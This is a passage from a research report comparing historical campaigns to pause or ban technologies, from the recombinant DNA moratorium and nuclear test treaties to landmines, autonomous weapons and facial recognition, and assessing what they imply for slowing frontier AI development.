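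In February 2025 some participants in an anniversary meeting at Asilomar endorsed a statement rejecting the idea that mirror life is inevitable. This is modest evidence of agreement, because organisers published any statement supported by 10% of those present, or about 30 people. The US policy of 2026 is firmer because it bars federal funding. But Huxiu reports that no government has yet banned the research by law and that scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage. Work continues on individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs.

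### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would reflect sunlight, for instance with particles released high in the atmosphere. Most of the pressure to pause this work came from outside the research teams. In 2010, ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, and its allies began calling for an end to outdoor tests. In 2012, British researchers cancelled a plan to pump water up a one-kilometre hose and spray it from a balloon, citing a patent dispute and the lack of rules for such tests.

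Harvard researchers later planned to release up to two kilograms of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. They intended to test the equipment in northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected, and Harvard's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight. In 2022 more than 60 scholars began a campaign for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. Harvard ended the balloon project in March 2024. Computer modelling and laboratory work continued, and an American start-up, Make Sunsets, sold "cooling credits" for small balloon releases.

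### Why researchers could stop

These fields were small enough for researchers to know one another. The 40 signers in 2012 included the heads of both groups that had made the airborne bird flu. According to Grace, the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that the field's small size also made agreement easier in the 1970s. The connections also crossed borders. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in drawing up guidelines on both continents.

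Funders played a smaller role in the 1974 pause, which had no formal enforcement, than in the guidelines that followed. Their power was clearest in 2013, when Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his H5N1 work that NIH didn't fund, while Kawaoka had to wait for the US government to finish its rules. Journals helped spread the calls for a pause, and *Science*, *Nature* and a third journal all printed the 1974 letter. Journals were weaker as enforcers, since they eventually published the full bird flu papers.

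Scientists who paused their research had little money at stake: a virologist lost time and perhaps a publication, but seldom any sales. Preventive and Make Sunsets both appeared after scientists had tried to set limits, and a company founded to do the restricted work has much less reason to respect those limits.

The pauses also covered only particular types of experiment. Berg's committee kept its list short partly so that others would accept it. Researchers give up little in such a narrow pause, but it may not slow the wider field much.

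### Is Asilomar a precedent for AI?

Grace makes the most careful case that it is, in a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Grace found that Asilomar shared several of the features that make work on AI risk look unpromising. The danger was fairly novel, the arguments were speculative, and the precautions had little value if the danger was not real. Eminent scientists still took the danger seriously, and social pressure was enough to stop the experiments. Grace noted a difference in 2015, which was that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce AI risk. That difference has since narrowed, as many employees of frontier companies signed the 2026 pacing letter.

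AI campaigners have deliberately used the connection. The organisers of a 2017 conference on AI principles chose Asilomar because of its history, and the 2023 pause letter cited those principles, as Quartz reported. But Berg's committee called for its pause before the Asilomar meeting, to give scientists time to agree on rules. The AI letter came six years after the principles, when companies were already selling the technology.

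Critics object that scientists at Asilomar were policing themselves. Blue and Hogan argue that the Asilomar model lets the people who develop a technology set the terms of public debate and regulation. The organisers excluded human genetic engineering and weapons from the discussion. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss the social consequences, but did not. Berg later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Grace adds that a lawyer's talk on the final evening about liability for accidents frightened participants into producing recommendations.

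This is a strong objection to Asilomar as a model of democratic decision-making, but it doesn't show that scientists can't restrain themselves. Fear of regulation and lawsuits seems to have made them more willing to show restraint. Their restraint may therefore have depended on a credible outside threat, so Asilomar provides little evidence of what researchers would do without one.

Commercialization had already begun before the pause, contrary to the other objection, that it came later. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) gives the dates. Cohen sent Stanford a description of the invention on 24 June 1974, a month before the letter that he and Boyer both signed. Stanford applied for a patent in November, during the pause, and Berg worried that publicity about it would derail the safety discussions. But Boyer didn't co-found the biotechnology company Genentech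 until April 1976, so no company had a product to give up during the pause.

Scientists found restraint harder once they were racing to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that after discovering the breach, they kept working with the results for weeks before destroying them. According to Grace, companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities because they had strong incentives and more money for safety. But the guidelines let those companies continue their main work, whereas a slowdown would require AI companies to do less of theirs.

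Berg believed that the prospect of commercial products later ended interest in banning the research. Cobb draws the same lesson for AI and thinks large financial interests already make it too late to do much to restrict development. Cobb's conclusion is too sweeping, since companies did accept costly safety rules. Asilomar is a reasonable precedent for AI companies agreeing on safety standards, but a weak one for their agreeing to slow down.

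### Coding the cases

The table uses the coding sheet and, like the list of 19 cases, separates bird flu from other gain-of-function work. Recombinant DNA is the only strict success, and only when judged by the deferred experiments rather than the whole field's output. Bird flu is the most borderline case. The pause bound the leading groups and stopped their experiments for a year, but only a handful of laboratories did such work, so it is not coded as a valuable and fast-moving technology. Coding it as one would make bird flu a second strict success.

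Cloning, genome editing and mirror life had almost no earlier activity to compare with, so nobody can show a measurable slowdown. Cloning is a loose success only if Clonaid counts as a leading actor. Solar geoengineering is potentially very valuable, but outdoor testing was never moving fast. The British cancellation in 2012 makes solar geoengineering a loose success. The Harvard cancellation came too late to count, more than ten years after the first organised call. Mirror life could still become a strict success before its five-year window ends in December 2029, but only if the field first starts moving much faster.

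| Case | Valuable and fast-moving? | Advocacy first? | Leading actors bound | Work slowed? | Years to restraint | Owed to advocacy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes | Most | Yes | Under 1 | High | Strict success |
| Bird flu | No | Yes | Most | Yes | Under 1 | High | Loose success |
| Other gain-of-function work | No | Yes | At least one | Yes | Under 1 | Medium | Loose success |
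| Human reproductive cloning | No | Yes | At least one | Unclear | About 4 | Low | Loose success (borderline) |
| Heritable genome editing | Yes | Yes | At least one | Unclear | About 4 | Medium | Loose success |
| Mirror bacteria | No | Yes | At least one | Unclear | Under 2 | High | Loose success so far |
| Outdoor solar geoengineering experiments | No | Yes | At least one | Unclear | About 2 | Medium | Loose success |

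## Treaties that limited or banned a technology

Scientists can stop their own experiments, but governments and companies control weapons and industrial chemicals, so campaigners against these technologies have usually asked for a treaty. Six of the seven campaigns below ended with governments signing one, although the nuclear freeze movement got a different treaty from the one it wanted. The treaties did not always slow the technology, because some countries gave up weapons they had little use for and others moved the restricted activity to a place the treaty did not cover.

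### Nuclear tests

On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One crew member died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. In May volunteers in Tokyo began a petition against hydrogen bombs that eventually collected more than 30 million signatures in Japan. In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by 9,235 scientists, according to the National Library of Medicine.

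Fallout alarmed people far from the test sites. It contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that passed from grass into milk and then into children's bones, because the body treats it like calcium. In December 1958 researchers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure how much children had absorbed.

By then testing had stopped. The Soviet Union announced a suspension in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. It resumed when the United States and Britain kept testing, but all three countries stopped that November while they negotiated a treaty. Each country had made its own promise to stop, and the moratorium lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union broke it in September 1961, and countries carried out more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year.

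Talks on a nuclear test ban had stalled over inspections. Instruments of the time could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered no more than three. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war, their leaders wanted an agreement badly enough to leave underground tests out. Negotiators in Moscow finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China refused to join.

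The table uses yearly counts from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997). The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests.

| Year | Atmospheric: US, Soviet Union, UK | Atmospheric: France, China | Underground: all countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 101 | 0 | 15 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1962 | 117 | 0 | 61 | 178 |
| 1963 | 4 | 0 | 46 | 50 |
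| 1964 | 0 | 1 | 59 | 60 |
| 1970 | 0 | 9 | 55 | 64 |
| 1980 | 0 | 1 | 53 | 54 |

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty moved nuclear testing underground without reducing it. Countries carried out an average of 51 tests a year in the decade ending in 1962 and 63 a year in the decade beginning in 1964. The number of tests fell by two-thirds from 1962 to 1964, but that comparison is misleading because 1962 was exceptional. To win support from American military leaders, President Kennedy had promised a vigorous underground programme. France and China carried out another 69 atmospheric tests between them, the last in 1980.

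The treaty greatly reduced fallout, since a fully contained underground explosion releases very little, as the United Nations notes. This probably weakened the campaign for a complete ban, because fallout had been the public's main worry. Governments did not conclude a comprehensive treaty until 1996, 42 years after Nehru's appeal, and it has never entered into force. Still, the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, last reviewed in October 2025, lists no tests since 1998 except North Korea's.

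Accounts differ on how much the campaigners achieved. The National Library of Medicine describes the two superpowers as "bowing to increased pressure", while EBSCO's *Scientists Campaign Against Nuclear Testing* says only that the scientists contributed to the negotiations. Other historians emphasise the fright of the Cuban crisis and Kennedy's hope of hindering China's bomb programme. Public fear of fallout explains why the superpowers discussed a test ban at all, but the crisis better explains why they signed in 1963. The campaign did more to bring about the 1958 moratorium, though all three countries had also just finished a round of tests, which made it a convenient time to stop.

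### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, and several peace groups called on the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. The idea was simple and quickly became popular. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and that November voters backed a freeze in eight of the nine states that voted on it statewide. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected a freeze that October.

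Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union froze its nuclear arsenal. In late 1983 NATO began deploying new American missiles in Western Europe, despite some of the largest demonstrations in the region's history. The following year Ronald Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze.

The movement's supporters often credit it with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. It did not cover British, French or Chinese missiles. Both superpowers also kept thousands of longer-range weapons and continued the modernisation that a freeze would have prevented. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

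The case for the movement's influence starts in November 1981, when Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles in Europe. European protesters had demanded something similar, and Reagan needed to calm them. Some American officials liked the proposal because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse it. It did, but the offer still stood when Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that Gorbachev had also absorbed many of the peace movement's ideas.

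Defenders of NATO's policy reply that the Soviet Union gave up its missiles only because NATO had deployed its own, against the protesters' wishes. Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending. The Soviet Union rejected the offer when the protests were at their height and accepted it years after they had faded, under a new leader. This timing suggests that NATO's deployment, or at least Gorbachev, mattered more than the protests.

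The Soviet Union's unilateral halt to nuclear testing, from August 1985 to February 1987, came closer to what the movement had asked for. The Acronym Institute counts 27 Soviet tests in 1984 and none in 1986, but the United States carried out 14 that year and the Soviet Union then resumed. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives part of the credit for the halt to Western scientists and doctors who were in contact with Soviet officials. The halt began five years and four months after the freeze campaign did, so it falls just outside the coding sheet's five-year limit.

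### Biological weapons

In September 1966, 22 American scientists publicly urged President Johnson to review the country's policy on chemical and biological weapons. About 5,000 had signed their petition by the following February. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and in November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. France and China stayed out until 1984, and Israel has never signed.

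The United States gave up little when Nixon renounced biological weapons. They act slowly and depend on the weather, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Scientists helped put these arguments to the government. One of the petition's organisers, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger and sent him papers on the subject. Public anger over the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam added to the pressure. Advocacy probably brought the decision forward, but it would have had much less chance of success against a weapon that American generals valued.

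The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons by 1973. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme. Within two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Biopreparat scientists used the new methods of genetic engineering to try to make germs that resisted antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the existence of the programme only in 1992.

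The treaty had no inspectors, so Soviet leaders ran little risk of being caught. Some of them also assumed that the United States was cheating. The treaty therefore ended the American programme, which the US government no longer wanted, but failed to stop the larger and more advanced Soviet one.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. CFCs drift intact through the lower atmosphere to the stratosphere, where sunlight releases their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFC production had been growing by about 10% a year. That November the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, petitioned the US government to ban CFCs in aerosol sprays.

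Consumers began to avoid aerosols before the government acted, and some manufacturers switched to other propellants. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols, and Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans. Western companies made just over 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1974 and about 600,000 in 1982. Production then grew again as demand rose for refrigeration, foam and solvents for cleaning electronics, and by 1987 it was back above 800,000 tonnes. The first round of restrictions had cut production by a quarter and delayed its growth by about 13 years.

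Environmentalists had less success with the remaining uses. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous, but it said the evidence was too weak. It shelved most of its research on substitutes around 1980. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to regulate further, and the settlement gave the agency a deadline. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, which became known as the ozone hole.

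DuPont announced in September 1986 that it would support international limits on CFCs. It feared that the United States would otherwise regulate alone and put American producers at a disadvantage to European ones. It also had a better chance than most rivals of selling substitutes, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. The company did not promise to end production until March 1988, after a scientific review found that ozone was also declining over populated areas.

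Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the campaign against CFCs began. It required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and again in 1992, when they agreed to end production by 1996. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries set up a fund to help pay for the change. By the mid-1990s the companies that had made over 800,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1987 were making less than a fifth as much. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of a banned CFC, which they traced largely to eastern China. These emissions fell after the Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement.

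The role of the ozone hole is disputed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that delegates left it out of the talks because scientists had not yet explained it. The measurements that tied it firmly to CFCs came out two weeks after the signing. The political scientist Karen Litfin argues that it mattered anyway, because it made delay feel dangerous. Litfin's view is more convincing, since delegates who avoided mentioning the hole still knew about it. The hole can't explain the aerosol bans of the 1970s, which came years before its discovery. Those bans are the clearest success for advocacy in any of the seven cases, because campaigners won them when the harm was still a hypothesis and no disaster was visible.

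### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were developing portable lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes from far away. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, held expert meetings on these weapons and began to press publicly for a ban in about 1993. Human Rights Watch joined the campaign and published details of American programmes in May 1995.

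The Pentagon had opposed a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it renounced these weapons in September 1995. It soon cancelled a rifle-mounted system that the army had been about to produce. On 13 October governments adopted a ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particularly cruel weapons. China, which had advertised such a laser at an arms fair that year, joined in 1998. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 2009, but kept to its 1995 policy in the meantime.

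The ban came before any army had deployed the weapons widely, and nobody is known to have done so since. It was also very narrow, because armies may still use lasers to find targets, guide bombs, disable sensors and temporarily dazzle people, even if these uses blind someone by accident. Military planners therefore kept nearly everything they valued about lasers, and they had reason to fear the banned weapons, which could have blinded their own troops. The campaign still deserves much of the credit, since the American army was about to start production and no accident or technical failure had stopped it.

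### Landmines

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Armies had laid tens of millions of mines, which kept killing farmers and children long after wars ended. Italy, one of the largest exporters, suspended production and exports in August 1994, and Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995.

Campaigners first sought a ban on landmines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where decisions require consensus. In May 1996 its members agreed only to tighter rules on how armies could use mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months and sign a complete ban. Because these talks were outside the CCW, countries that wanted exceptions could no longer block the rest. The United States asked for an exception to keep mines in South Korea and withdrew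 when other governments refused. In December 1997, just over five years after the campaign began, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and South Korea did not join the treaty. Of the five countries in the latest Stanford ranking, only the United Kingdom joined, so an AI treaty with the same members would fall two countries short of the market question's agreement condition.

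The treaty still changed a great deal. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal exports have almost stopped. The number of countries making mines fell from over 50 to about a dozen. Recorded casualties dropped from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, then rose again with the wars in Syria, Ukraine and Myanmar. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which had accepted the ban when they felt safe, gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia.

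Few historians doubt that the campaign was the main cause of the landmine ban. Sympathetic governments, publicity from Princess Diana's visits to minefields, and mines' low military value also helped. In 1996 a group of retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. Mines were also cheap and old, so companies and armies had no future breakthroughs to give up.

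### Autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London on 23 April 2013. It wanted a treaty banning the development, production and use of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Our campaign and call to action*). Its founders deliberately followed earlier successes. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch said the coalition would work much like the landmine campaign (Global Issues, *Global Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Will Sidestep Landmines*, 2013).

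Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the CCW since 2014, and most now support some kind of control. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The campaign counts 98 countries that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

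The countries that matter most have resisted controls on AI weapons. In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from a draft text on the last day of a round of UN talks, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026). One safeguard would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably, and another would have required people to review targets selected by AI. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of most other delegations, and small delegations could not keep up with the changes.

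The CCW's review conference that November was supposed to start treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened over the week. Most governments began in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night they had offered to negotiate an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning they dropped the question of whether it would be binding. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions, and by half past three both had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the same outcome, in which governments will "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 and decide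 later whether to make it binding.

Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", JURIST reports. That description is too generous after more than 12 years of talks. The CCW gives the United States and Russia a veto. Supporters could follow the landmine campaign and negotiate outside the CCW, as Løvold recommends, but the two countries would probably not join the resulting treaty, so it would not restrain the countries doing much of the development.

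Meanwhile, the United States is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it announced a new military command for them on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials were setting deadlines for the command by December. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has asked for $50 billion to scale up autonomous and robotic systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). ABC News reports that activists themselves say armed drones able to strike independently have appeared only in some conflicts so far. Nothing suggests that the campaign is why their use has been limited.

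This is the closest of the seven cases to frontier AI because the technology is improving quickly, the leading military powers want it, and no catastrophe has yet forced them to reconsider. The campaign had a clear demand, experienced organisers and majority support among governments, so its failure is more informative than an obscure campaign's would be.

### Coding the cases

Nuclear testing is the hardest case to code. The 1963 treaty took nine years and did not reduce the number of tests, so on its own it would be neither a strict nor a loose success. The 1958 moratorium came about four and a half years after the first organised calls to stop testing, bound all three countries then testing, and cut the number of tests from 116 to zero. It is a strict success under the coding sheet's rules. Counting it is consistent with counting the recombinant DNA pause, which was much shorter. But a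 reader who thinks a restraint should outlast its first serious crisis would exclude it.

The restrictions on CFCs come close to being a second strict success. The aerosol bans took effect within about four years and measurably slowed a growing industry. But the United States made a little under half of the world's CFCs in 1974, and the other countries with early bans were small producers, so the bans bound one leading actor rather than most of them. The Montreal Protocol did bind most of them, but it came eight years too late to qualify.

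Biological weapons count as a loose success because of Nixon's decision in 1969, and landmines because of Italy's suspension in 1994, even though both treaties came slightly after the five-year limit. The attribution column refers to the restraint counted in each row. The freeze had no restraint within the limit, so its entry refers to the INF Treaty.

| Case | Valuable and fast-moving? | Advocacy first? | Leading actors bound | Work slowed? | Years to restraint | Owed to advocacy | Result |
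|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons tests | Yes | Yes | Most | Yes, until 1961 | About 4½ (treaty: 9) | Medium | Strict success (borderline) |
| New nuclear weapons (freeze) | Yes | Yes | None in time | No | None in time (INF Treaty: over 7) | Low | Failure |
| Biological weapons | No | Yes | At least one | Only in the US | About 3 (treaty: over 5) | Medium | Loose success |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | At least one | Yes | About 4 (treaty: 13) | High | Loose success (nearly strict) |
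| Blinding laser weapons | No | Yes | Most | Yes | About 2 | High | Loose success |
| Anti-personnel landmines | No | Yes | At least one | Yes | Under 2 (treaty: over 5) | High | Loose success |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | None | No | None after 13 | None to attribute | Failure |

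## Public campaigns against civilian technologies

Campaigners against civilian technologies usually target a particular power plant, budget or customer, and rarely ask for a treaty. They can therefore win in one country while companies continue in another.

### Nuclear power

American utilities ordered 41 nuclear reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Orders had nearly stopped before March 1979, when a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, point out that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 also came before the accident. Even so, people often blame the accident for the collapse in orders, and Poberejsky, in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argues that it halted the growth of the American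 reactor fleet.

Utilities ordered and later abandoned about 120 reactors, according to *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*. They also kept finishing others, and 87 reactors began operating between 1973 and 1987, according to the Congressional Research Service. A forecaster would therefore date the slowdown to the mid-1970s if measuring it by orders, but more than a decade later if measuring it by new plants.

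Protesters slowed the industry mainly through the courts and licensing hearings. In July 1971, local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a ruling that the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal regulator, had to consider all of a plant's environmental effects, not just radiation. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) describes the ruling as a major cause, though not the only one, of a large licensing backlog and higher licensing costs. Critics then challenged the rules for emergency cooling systems in hearings that lasted a year and a half and made reactor safety a national issue. Time reports that safety and environmental concerns lengthened the average construction time from about seven years in 1970 to twelve about a decade later. These delays were expensive because utilities paid interest on plants that were not yet selling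 electricity.

Nuclear construction also slowed for reasons unrelated to protest. Growth in American energy use fell from 7% a year to 1% or 2% in the 1970s, so utilities needed fewer new plants of any kind. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* says that no reactor construction began between 1977 and 2013, largely because gas looked cheaper and earlier projects had run late. The association represents the nuclear industry, so it has some reason to prefer that explanation to public hostility.

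*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that local political conditions in the United States were correlated with the cost and construction time of nuclear plants but not of coal plants. This correlation doesn't prove that opposition caused the delays, but a general problem such as high interest rates should have affected coal plants too. Weak demand probably explains most of the fall in orders after 1974, while opposition probably did more to delay plants already under way. Opponents of data centres now raise similar local objections.

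In West Germany, protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the utility never built it. The anti-nuclear movement helped create the Green Party, which entered the national government in 1998 and negotiated a phase-out of nuclear power. A later government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 but reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

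Other countries kept building reactors. France built more than 50 despite large protests in the 1970s, and China went from three in 2000 to more than 55 by 2025. Still, the number of reactors worldwide rose only from 420 in 1989 to 443 in 2019, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. The growth of nuclear power therefore slowed worldwide, but this took decades and resulted from three serious accidents and cheaper competitors as well as protest.

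### Supersonic airliners

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the US government to developing a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly at more than twice the speed of sound. Britain and France were already working on Concorde, and American officials feared losing the market to them. The main drawback was the sonic boom, a shock wave that sounds like an explosion to people in a strip tens of miles wide under the plane's whole route. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. Only 73% of the residents polled afterwards thought they could learn to tolerate the booms, and more than 15,000 people complained.

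*The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes how William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, and John Edsall, a Harvard biologist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967. The league grew to about 4,000 members. Shurcliff ran it on evenings and weekends and addressed its newsletters with a homemade machine.

The plane also had technical problems. Boeing gave up its original design in 1968 because the machinery that moved the wings was too heavy, and the planned weight rose to more than twice Kennedy's target. Two reviews commissioned by President Nixon in 1969 were unfavourable, and one recommended ending the programme. Nixon continued it anyway, to keep the United States ahead in aviation.

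Before 1970, Congress had approved money for the supersonic transport (SST) by wide margins. That year environmental groups formed a coalition against the SST and made it an issue in the elections. Fifteen prominent economists also opposed it, including Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith, who disagreed on most other issues. The House approved funding that year by only 176 votes to 172, and the Senate rejected it in December. On 18 March 1971 the House voted 217 to 204 to delete $134 million for the prototypes, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I*. Six days later the Senate refused by 51 to 46 to restore the money. The government had already spent nearly $1 billion on the project.

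Historians disagree about why the SST was cancelled. *The Great Boomdoggle* says sonic booms were the key to the campaigners' victory, while Primack and von Hippel think Congress acted mainly because it had better uses for the money. For *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, Bell (1974) sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress, particularly those who had switched sides, and concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental opposition could have won alone. Politicians may revise their reasons afterwards, but Bell's conclusion fits the timing best, because the SST's finances had looked poor since 1963 and Congress kept funding it until the public objected.

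In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in the United States. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, but airlines flew only 14 of them, mostly across the Atlantic, and retired the last in 2003. High fuel use explains much of Concorde's commercial failure, but the ban also closed many of the routes where speed would have been most valuable.

The ban has outlasted both the campaign and the aircraft. In July 2026, following an order from President Trump, the FAA proposed replacing it with a noise standard that would allow supersonic flights whose booms do not reach the ground. The FAA's *Supersonic Flight* gives mid-2027 as the target for finishing that rule and a second on noise limits. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond noted in *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) that environmental and noise groups were already signalling opposition.

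### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began growing GM soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996. When the first shipments reached Europe that autumn, Greenpeace and other groups organised protests at the ports. Europeans had little trust in food regulators, because the British government had admitted in March that people could probably catch a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

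The European Union (EU) stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998 without ever passing a moratorium. Several governments made clear that they would block every application, and in June 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, said they would do so until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The freeze ended in May 2004, when the EU approved a type of GM sweetcorn for import as food. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules.

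Farmers elsewhere hardly slowed their planting of GM crops. The industry-backed group ISAAA estimated that these crops covered 28 million hectares worldwide in 1998 and 81 million in 2004. The total has since passed 200 million, mainly in the United States, Brazil and Argentina.

The effect on Europe was large and lasting. Applications for field trials there fell by roughly three-quarters in the years after 1998. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, is still grown commercially in the EU, mostly in Spain. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. Yet the EU still imports millions of tonnes of GM soybeans a year to feed its livestock, so European consumers support GM farming abroad.

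European opposition also influenced some decisions outside Europe. Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, shelved its herbicide-resistant wheat in 2004, partly because North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. The opposition worked only for a crop that depended on reluctant buyers, and did little to restrain GM maize and soybeans, which farmers could sell as animal feed.

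### Facial recognition

Facial recognition is the closest case to AI companies pausing under public pressure, because three large technology companies did so within four days. The campaign began in May 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union and dozens of other groups asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition, its facial recognition software, to governments. That February, researchers had shown that some commercial systems misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. Amazon refused. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own police and other agencies from using facial recognition.

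A police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis on 25 May 2020, and protests against racism in policing spread across the country. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it had stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law governing it. The protests explain the timing, but they were about policing in general. Without two years of campaigning on facial recognition, the companies would probably have responded differently.

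The promises have had mixed fates:

- **IBM** signed a contract worth about £55 million with the British government in 2023 for a biometrics system that was to include face matching for police. The company said this was consistent with its promise, which covered only "general purpose" products.
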